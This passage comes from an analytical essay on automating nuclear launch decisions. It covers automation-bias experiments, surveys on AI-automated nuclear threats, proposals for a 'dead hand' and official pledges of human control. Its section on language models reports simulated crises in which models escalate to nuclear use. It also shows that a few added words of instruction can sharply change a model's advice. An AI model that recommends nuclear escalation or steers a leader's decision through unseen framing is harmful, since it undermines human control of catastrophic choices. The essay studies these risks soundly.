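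Professional experience does not seem to stop people from relying too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulation. The pilots missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

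Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared students working alone with students working in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to make omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't flag) and commission errors (following the aid's wrong advice). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The finding about pairs gives reason to doubt that a second officer in a missile bunker would help catch a machine's mistake, though the main purpose of having two is to stop one of them from launching without an order.

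Later experiments used tasks closer to war. In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, identified one of them from memory, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but the volunteers reversed their judgement most of the time when it did, and their accuracy fell substantially.

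Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short briefing on AI could therefore make an official trust it more without making him much better at spotting errors.

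These findings apply most directly to the officers who assess warnings, because they can check a machine's report against other evidence. The students' computer was usually right, so following it was a sensible way to save effort, whereas almost all the warnings duty officers saw were false. The officers therefore probably learned to doubt the machine, which would protect them from commission errors. New software that raised far fewer false alarms could reverse this, since officers would have much less practice at disbelieving it.

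The experiments are less informative about launch crews, who have no instrument that could show that an order is a mistake. A crew that launches is mainly obeying people, which experiments on trust in machines do not measure. No experiment has tested heads of government either. They hear the computers' results from senior officers, who may already have decided how much to believe those results.

### Whether an automated threat is more believable

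The experiments on automation bias concern people who fail to use the control they have. A leader might also give up control on purpose to frighten an opponent.

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be close to suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer can make a threat more believable, because the leader can no longer back down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. This works only if the other driver sees him do it, so a secret system such as Perimeter could not have made threats more believable in this way.

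To test the idea, they surveyed the British public twice and members of parliament once, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. All three surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

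In one version of the scenario, humans keep control of the launch decision. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order. In the second, they also confirm that the system is on. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

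| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference; about 39% for both threats |
| Support for NATO acting anyway | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might use one by mistake even if NATO held back | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

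Only the first survey supported the theory's full prediction, that people find the automated threat more believable and so become more willing to give in. In that survey, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Its wording was also the bluntest, with the statement that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". The researchers removed this statement from the later surveys because a real system might include a human override. In the second survey, people still found the automated threat more believable, but there was no longer clear evidence that it made them more willing to give in.

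The results for members of parliament are the hardest to interpret. They became less willing to defend Estonia, even though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either. The sample is also small, and the nine-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 members. Each member saw both versions of the threat, which made the purpose of the comparison fairly easy to guess.

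There is a further difficulty with the public results. Suppose *a* is the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO acts, *b* is the chance if it holds back, *C* is the cost of such an attack and *V* is the value of defending Estonia. NATO should act when:

V > (a − b) × C

In the first survey, automation raised *a* by about 12 points and *b* by about 13, so the difference between them, which is the benefit of backing down, hardly changed. A respondent who reasoned only from these numbers would have had no more reason to give in to the automated threat than to the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might make the target back down. That makes sense if Russia would then switch the system off, but much less sense if Russia would leave it on.

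*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports on a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the vague one. Stating the threat openly therefore also gave Russia some leverage, and a leader can do that without building anything. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A country that made such a threat might therefore gain an advantage in one crisis but face a better-armed opponent later.

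A real government would struggle to make the threat as convincing as the survey did. In the survey's scenario, respondents learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government would be very unlikely to share its source code and would have a reason to claim it had automated its weapons when it had not. They think a claim could still work if the other side thought it had a reasonable chance of being true. They may be right, but they did not test this, because every respondent read that the system existed.

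They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and warn strongly against building such a system. Their reasons include malfunctions, hacking, automation bias and uncontrolled escalation. They want nuclear-armed countries to protect their second-strike forces, so that fewer governments feel they need automatic retaliation. They also want these countries to agree not to automate launches, although they admit nobody may be able to verify such an agreement.

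### Language models in imaginary crises

Language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns in their training data. They might summarise intelligence or suggest options for a president's advisers, so researchers have begun to test what they recommend in simulated crises. Nobody in these studies proposes giving them launch authority. The results range from almost no nuclear use to nuclear use in nearly every simulation, and much of the difference comes from how the tests were designed.

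*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found very little nuclear use by the eight models it tested. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis between states. The models chose from a fixed list of actions. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

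In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The researchers then added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

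The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may not be a bias, because some countries' real policies rely more heavily on nuclear threats. But it means that a test with one imaginary country may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give a real one.

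The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to compare with these results, so they cannot say whether officials would have been more cautious. The list of actions also left out asking for more information, which was the first thing the officers did in the real alarms of 1979 and 1980.

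Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more escalation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games as the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

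In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets in the area of fighting. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. Full nuclear war occurred only three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did in about 7 per cent of their moves.

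The rules of the games pushed strongly in this direction:

- **Territory.** The side that took the more escalatory action gained ground, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side with a large enough lead won outright.
- **Threats.** A threat against the enemy's cities earned its full value only after someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon.
- **Accidents.** Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. This rule caused two of the three full nuclear wars.
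- **Instructions.** In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably "survive and dominate". Another told them that they had to consider "all options" because their country faced destruction. All three full nuclear wars occurred in these two scenarios.

The models did not see the numbers behind the scoring, but they could see who was gaining ground. Under these rules, conceding normally meant losing territory, with no reward for avoiding a nuclear war. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would advise a government whose main aim was to survive. The count of nuclear use also appears to include actions that accidents made worse, so the 95 per cent figure may somewhat overstate how often the models chose it.

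The rules do not fully explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne thinks its training had taught it a restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, though nobody outside the company that trained it can check this. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

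In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether a short instruction can also make a model less aggressive. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. It played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action earned points for how far it escalated the conflict. The researchers changed the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, or added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

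| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. The conflict still grew worse over the 14 days in every version the researchers tracked day by day, but more slowly. They ran each version only ten times, on one model, and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

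Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can easily control escalation. Their results also suggest that whoever writes the instructions has a great deal of influence over the advice, since adding 50 words can more than halve the escalation. A president who reads only the recommendation would not know about that influence. The KGB had similar influence over the score that reached the Politburo, because it chose the weights for VRYAN.

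### Oversight in practice

Automation bias would make a language model's advice riskier. An adviser might ask a model once, receive a confident recommendation with reasons, and never learn that a second attempt would have produced a different one. The flight-simulator students had gauges that contradicted the computer, but an adviser with one answer has nothing to compare it with unless he asks again. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers ask each question repeatedly, and the same precaution would be sensible for anyone using such a tool in government. But asking repeatedly takes longer, and nobody has tested whether officials would notice the disagreement or just accept the most common answer.

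A leader who had promised to keep a human in the loop could still claim in a crisis that he had given up control, whether or not he had. The sources disagree on whether Russia has made such a promise. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia for their scenario partly because it had not, while Jensen and colleagues include it among seven nuclear-armed countries that have done so "in some form". The surveys give leaders a reason to keep such promises vague, because a threat that might be automatic can frighten an opponent more than one that certainly is not. That reason seems fairly weak, however, because the members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable.

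None of these experiments reproduces a decision to launch. The students knew that no aircraft would crash, the politicians were answering a questionnaire, and a language model has nothing to lose in a war. The direction in which this distorts the results is unclear, because fear might make a president check everything twice or make him welcome a definite answer from a machine. According to Danilevich, even the simulated attack in the 1972 exercise badly frightened Brezhnev.

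## Explanations for keeping the decision with people

In the 1972 exercise, Soviet officers gave Brezhnev a button and waited for him to press it. By then the United States had owned nuclear-explosion sensors for more than ten years, so a government that wanted to automate the launch decision could have tried.

Historians and analysts have offered seven explanations for why people kept the launch decision: the machines were unreliable, there was no data on real attacks to base rules on, leaders wanted political control, military organisations preferred human authority, law and accountability required a human decision, a secure second strike made speed unnecessary, and the technology was too crude to do more.

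All seven explanations sound convincing for missiles aimed at another country. They are harder to apply to Safeguard, whose computers could choose targets and fire nuclear interceptors once officers had released the system. They also have to explain why Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter and why the generals apparently turned it down.

### Crude technology, faults and missing data

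Crude technology is the weakest explanation for keeping the launch decision with people. An automatic launch needs only a sensor, a rule and a transmitter. The Bomb Alarm System was reporting explosions in 1961, and a few years later officers in an aircraft could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Engineers could probably have connected the two systems with 1960s equipment, although the alarm system's frequent faults would have made the result very dangerous. Technology did limit assessment, because no computer of the period could judge whether an attack made political sense.

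Unreliability is a better explanation, and some of the people involved gave it themselves. Danilevich said Soviet work on automatic triggers stopped because they were dangerous and unreliable. Fred Iklé, who held senior American posts in arms control and defence, said that any witness who promised a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture was "a fool" (quoted in Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). But the Army let Safeguard's software fire interceptors even though it had never been used in battle. Faults mattered more for missiles aimed at the Soviet Union because a mistake with those could have started a war.

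As Horowitz and colleagues point out, nobody has any data on the signs that come before a surprise nuclear attack. Warning officers knew quite well what a missile looked like to a satellite, because they had seen thousands of rocket launches, fires and reflections. But a country preparing to strike first may look exactly like one preparing to fire on warning because it fears a strike, and its leaders may not have decided yet. An analyst who writes rules for recognising an attack is therefore guessing, and a program that learns from examples has none to learn from. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, adds that apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, there is no record of nuclear war from which software could learn what response to recommend.

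The Soviet engineers could use physics to write rules for detecting a nuclear explosion, which helps to explain why they chose to automate that task. Nuclear tests had shown both superpowers how an explosion affects light, ground and air, so a trigger based on these effects did not require a guess about American intentions. The designers of Safeguard could also write their rules from physics, since an object falling towards North Dakota on a missile's path was dangerous whatever anyone in Moscow intended.

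Sankaran suggests training an algorithm on the data that do exist, those from past false alarms, so that during an alert it could produce reasons to think no attack was happening. The idea is attractive because it would give a frightened president a reason to wait. But there are only a few well-documented alarms, all of them false, and a program trained only on those might classify a real attack as a false alarm. Officers have the same shortage of examples, and Petrov was partly guessing too.

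### Politicians, officers and blame

American leaders wanted political control. Sankaran describes a task force that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, set up to study nuclear command. Earle Partridge, the general who had told a news magazine about his advance permission to use nuclear weapons, led it. The task force concluded that the weapons "had outstripped the ability to command and control them" and recommended centralised command with much stronger civilian oversight. Coded locks and sealed orders served the same aim.

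However, a leader who wants political control has at least as much reason to distrust disobedient officers as machines, since a computer will not join a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of its own generals might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. The wish for political control therefore explains very well why a launch needed the president's order, but not why people had to carry out every later step. Eisenhower also gave away some of that control for cases where he thought there would be no time to ask him.

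There is better evidence that military organisations themselves preferred human control. Horowitz and colleagues expect armed forces to have a strong bias towards human control of nuclear weapons, because everyone in them understands what the weapons do. This fits well with Surikov's account of the rejected automatic trigger, in which, if he remembered correctly, the men who would have had to operate it were more cautious than those who wanted to build it.

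Warning officers frequently saw their computers make mistakes, which may have strengthened that caution. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing either make a mistake. Many then chose the human forecaster even though they had seen the algorithm do better.

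But officers objected only to particular uses of automation. The Navy lets Phalanx fire without human approval, and in 1980 a rule left Strategic Air Command's duty controller almost no discretion about alerting the bombers. The Army resisted SAGE mainly over which service would give the orders.

One argument for keeping the decision with people is that they can be held accountable. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, quotes an IBM training document from the 1970s as saying that "a computer can never be held accountable". After a nuclear war there might be no court left to hold anyone accountable, so punishment is a weak reason for involving people. Responsibility probably does more good before a war. Petrov said he "didn't want to be the one" who started a third world war. That fear, which had no equivalent in the computers of his day, gave him a reason to look for another explanation.

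The same fear can also lead leaders to give up the decision. A leader as unwilling to take responsibility as Khrushchev and Brezhnev reportedly were might welcome a machine, or a group of officers in a bunker, that would make the decision for him.

Law explains very little of the Cold War record. Eisenhower's instructions show that he thought he could make the launch decision years in advance, so American officials did not read the law as requiring a president to decide at the moment of launch. Congress's statement on AI in nuclear command came decades after the main choices.

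### How certain a machine would have to be

A formula makes the second-strike argument more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *F* the loss from launching on a false warning, and *M* the loss from failing to launch in time against a real attack. *M* includes only the extra harm from the delay, because a launch does not stop warheads already on their way.

If the machine launches, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If nobody launches in time, it is p × M. Automatic launch is therefore better only when:

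p > F ÷ (F + M)

This is the reasoning applied to a ship's missile defence, rearranged to give a threshold. The table holds *F* at 100 and varies *M*.

| Loss from not launching in time (*M*) | Situation | Certainty needed for automatic launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retaliation is almost guaranteed | 99% |
| 5 | Most of the force survives an attack | 95% |
| 25 | Much of the force is vulnerable | 80% |
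| 100 | Failing to launch is as bad as starting a war by mistake | 50% |

In the worked example of false alarms, a warning from two independent sensors was right 47 per cent of the time on an ordinary day, which is below the launch threshold for even the most insecure country in the table. In a crisis the figure rose to about 99 per cent, which is above the threshold for a country with a fairly secure force. Under the formula alone, that country should then launch. But if one in ten of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared fault, a double warning in a crisis would be right only about 75 per cent of the time. A secure second strike therefore raises the threshold a great deal but does not rule out automatic launch in every case.

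The formula also makes an unfair comparison, because it sets a machine that always fires against a country that never fires in time. The real alternative is usually a person. Suppose that person would launch on a share *a* of false warnings and would be too late for a share *b* of real ones. Automatic launch is then better only when:

p > (1 − a)F ÷ ((1 − a)F + bM)

If the person launches on 10 per cent of false warnings and is too late for 20 per cent of real attacks, the threshold rises from 50 to 82 per cent for the most insecure country and from 95 to 99 per cent for the country with *M* at 5. Even a rather fallible person is worth keeping, unless they approve every warning. In that case *a* is 1, the threshold falls to zero, and the person adds nothing that a machine could not.

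No one can measure *F* or *M*, so these figures only illustrate the argument. But they do explain why a country would automate the defence of its missile silos while leaving the launch decision to people, which is roughly what the United States did. *F* was much smaller for Safeguard, which defended the silos, than for a launch at the Soviet Union, and waiting even a minute could have meant losing the silos.

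The formula fits American war planning less well. If Davis is right, retaliation was assured, which made *M* small, yet launching under attack was still the operational default. American planners kept the president in charge but still acted as if speed mattered. The second-strike argument explains why they had little to gain from replacing him with a machine, but not why they gave him so few minutes to decide.

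### Insecure countries and automation

Horowitz and colleagues use this argument to predict which countries will automate. A government that is confident of retaliating loses little if its warning system misses an attack, so it has no reason to accept the risk of accidents. A government that fears losing its weapons or its command system has more to gain, and may automate early warning, the choice of targets or even the launch procedure. In the formula, insecurity makes *M* larger, which lowers the threshold.

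Horowitz and colleagues see signs of this in attitudes to error. American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about a real attack that their sensors miss. The researchers connect that fear with China's heavy investment in software that helps officers recognise an attack quickly. This supports the prediction for decision aids, but it is not evidence that China is automating launch.

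Perimeter partly supports the theory, because the less secure of the two superpowers built the more automatic system. But the comparison is a weak test because it involves only two countries. Horowitz and colleagues also used Perimeter to illustrate their argument, so it is not independent evidence for it.

The timing does not fit a simple version of the theory. Soviet long-range forces were at their weakest in the early 1960s, but the command rockets came in the 1970s, when the country had far more missiles. The engineers may not have been able to build them sooner. Soviet leaders also probably feared more for their command system than for their weapons. Horowitz and colleagues list a threatened command system among the reasons to automate, and that part of their theory fits Perimeter best.

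Other insecure countries responded differently. For decades China had a small nuclear force and poor early warning, yet there is no public evidence that it built an automatic launch system. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it hid its missiles. Britain depends on very few submarines and gives their captains sealed letters. Insecurity seems to make governments look for ways to retaliate after a surprise attack, and automation is only one of them.

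The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much Perimeter might have helped a Soviet leader to wait. If switching on Perimeter had cut *M* from 100 to 5, the certainty he needed before launching on a warning would have risen from 50 to 95 per cent.

Some American specialists think Russia still needs such a system. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with the former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, is billed as explaining why the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". This judgement about Russia's need matches what the theory predicts, but it isn't evidence of what Russia has built.

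### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States should consider such a system too. They wrote in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, that new Russian weapons had left so little time to respond that the existing command system might be too slow. Klare quotes their proposal for an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than people could.

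The president would still have made a choice, since someone would have had to approve the responses beforehand. Eisenhower had done something similar, but he left the final judgement to his commanders. The words "detects, decides, and directs" suggest a system that would act on warning. Such a system would have been riskier than an automatic Perimeter, which would have waited for a nuclear explosion.

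O'Brien replied within a month. He denied that the new weapons changed much:

- **Avangard**, a glider that carries a warhead at very high speed, is hard to track but slower over a long flight than an ordinary missile, so it gives leaders more warning.
- **Poseidon**, the nuclear torpedo, cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska and would have trouble getting close enough to Washington.
- **Cruise missiles** fired from submarines could hit Washington with very little warning, but they have been able to do that for decades.

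Klare takes the shortage of time more seriously than O'Brien does. He points to new high-speed missiles that might reach their targets in as little as five minutes and might carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Both writers can be right, because Klare mostly describes shorter-range missiles aimed at nearby radars and command posts, while O'Brien describes attacks on the American leadership. The short flight times are therefore a bigger problem for forces in Europe and Asia than for the president.

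O'Brien's second argument is that information is less reliable in a nuclear crisis than in a board game. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a computer's victories at Go, in which the program always has the position of every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to the sensors and might then destroy the satellites and cables that carried the remaining data. O'Brien admits that how well people would cope is an open question, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better and thinks it might do far worse.

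His alternatives are more ordinary. The United States could add mobile command posts and spare communications, give submarine captains letters like the British ones, or restore in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft. Each would make it less dangerous to wait, which lowers *M* without creating a new way to start a war by mistake. These measures answer Lowther and McGiffin well because they address the danger the two describe and leave the decision with a person.

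Critics usually understate the case for the proposal. Its main purpose was to deter attack, but the formula leaves out this effect by treating the chance of an attack as fixed. If an enemy knew that retaliation was automatic, it might never attack. The question is then whether the system would prevent more wars than it started.

The false-alarm example allows a rough comparison of the wars an automatic system would start and prevent. Its invented figures were one attack in about 270 years and one false alarm per sensor every 300 days. If one in 100 of those false alarms came from a shared fault, both sensors would report a false attack at the same time about once every 82 years. An automatic system that required two sensors would then start about three wars for each one it prevented, even if it deterred every attack. Its designers would have to make shared faults far rarer, and they could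 never test whether they had succeeded. Deterrence would also depend on convincing an enemy that the system was real.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea. Klare reports that Shanahan called himself the department's strongest supporter of AI but made an exception for nuclear command. On reading that the United States needed such a system, he said, "my immediate answer is, 'No. We do not.'" He also cited "the immaturity of technology today", a reason that could weaken as the technology improves.

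Klare worries more about a gradual change than about a dead hand. The Pentagon was building a network to collect sensor data and recommend actions to conventional forces. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this network and nuclear command were "intertwined", although some nuclear parts would stay separate. Software that nobody would have approved for nuclear use might influence nuclear decisions through the conventional system. Klare also fears a "flash war", in which each side's computers classify the other's precautions as preparations for attack and recommend further precautions. He goes too far when he writes that machines are incapable of doubt like Petrov's. A program can report that two sensors give conflicting readings, though it would have more trouble detecting that an apparently clear warning makes no sense.

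### What governments have promised

Governments have only recently begun to make formal promises about AI and nuclear weapons. The table lists the main American, British, French and Chinese texts up to 2025.

| Text | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are "critical" |
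| British policy on AI in defence, 2022 | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times | How far AI may shape what the prime minister hears |
| Joint US, British and French paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Which actions are "critical", and how others could check |
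| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and advice before the decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Assessment before the president's order, and any penalty |

The American promise of 2022 is unusually broad, because "informing" the president includes warning him. General Cotton repeated it almost word for word in 2025, so it outlasted the administration that wrote it. The review is still only policy, which a president can replace. The joint paper is a political statement, not a treaty. The British promise covers all of nuclear control, but its wording is so general that many arrangements would satisfy it.

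The agreement between Biden and Xi was the first of its kind between their countries. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a valuable first step. The agreement covers only the launch decision, so either country could let software assess the warning, choose the targets and recommend a strike, as long as a person then approved it.

Unlike the other texts, Section 1638 is law. In the wording Hays quotes, AI should not compromise the working of the weapons, the checks that orders are genuine, or the need for human action in carrying out the president's decision. But the section is a statement of policy, and "should" is a weak word in a law. A bill introduced in 2023 would have forbidden the government to spend money on a nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

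These texts give few reasons, but their wording suggests some. The British promise emphasises political control. Section 1638 is mainly about safeguards against a launch without a valid order. Cotton said that AI would stay subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". None of these statements depends on the technology being immature. If governments meant what they wrote, better software alone would not release them from the promise. Shanahan's remark left more room for a change of mind.

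A promise to keep a human in the loop can do little to bind a government, because outsiders could not see a change to the software. A 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other had the same weakness. Horowitz and colleagues write that American missiles were set to hit open ocean, but that crews could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. Russian missiles would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if someone launched them without a flight plan. Neither government could see the other's settings.

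In 2026 more governments took a position, but the new commitments were no more precise. On 19 October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a United Nations committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a legal agreement with other countries. Such an agreement could protect human control more than a statement about AI, since a country that has ruled out striking first has less need to act within minutes.

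A month later the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source that cites the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. Their joint declaration of 19 November contains no such agreement. The version in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

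Trump and Xi apparently went further in their own meeting. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He said that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". The exact terms are uncertain because this is one official's description in a television interview, reported by Reuters and published in AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

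If Bessent described it accurately, the new understanding covers more weapons than the 2024 statement but requires only that people be "involved", which is weaker than having control. Even a fully automatic Perimeter would involve a human, because a leader would have switched it on.

Russia's position is the least clear. It joined the declaration in Shenzhen, which doesn't address human control of the launch decision, and specialists disagree about whether it has promised such control elsewhere. The effect of a promise would depend on how Perimeter works. Russia could accept human control without changing anything if officers in a bunker still have to launch the command rockets, but if the version that Korobushin described exists, it would have to alter the system or interpret the promise very loosely.

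Pravda.Ru also reports that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which called for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, and the stated objection was that vague language might restrict military development. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. The vote suggests that the nuclear powers are willing to promise human control in their own words, but are wary of wording that others could use to judge their equipment.

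AI in nuclear command does not seem urgent to the people in charge of it. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon is less interested in nuclear uses of AI than in using it for planning, intelligence and office work. Vaddi recalls that nuclear specialists in the previous administration asked why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Pravda.Ru describes physical safeguards, including mechanical locks that need two keys and one-way data links, which would let analytical software send information to a command centre but never access the launch system. An inspector could examine such equipment without reading secret code, if governments ever allowed it.

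Physical barriers would not protect the quality of the decision. Hays gives the example of software that reroutes messages around damaged lines and accidentally leaves out someone who should have taken part. A person would still give the order, which would satisfy most of the official promises, but authority would have passed to whoever was still connected. He recommends designing the whole procedure around human judgement, such as by showing leaders several courses of action and their drawbacks instead of a yes-or-no choice.

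Horowitz and colleagues suggest a smaller change to warning displays. Petrov's screen showed a missile strike warning, but the satellite had measured only a flash. If the screen had shown a flash instead, it would have been easier for him to doubt the warning. But the officer would then have to work out what the flash meant, which takes time.
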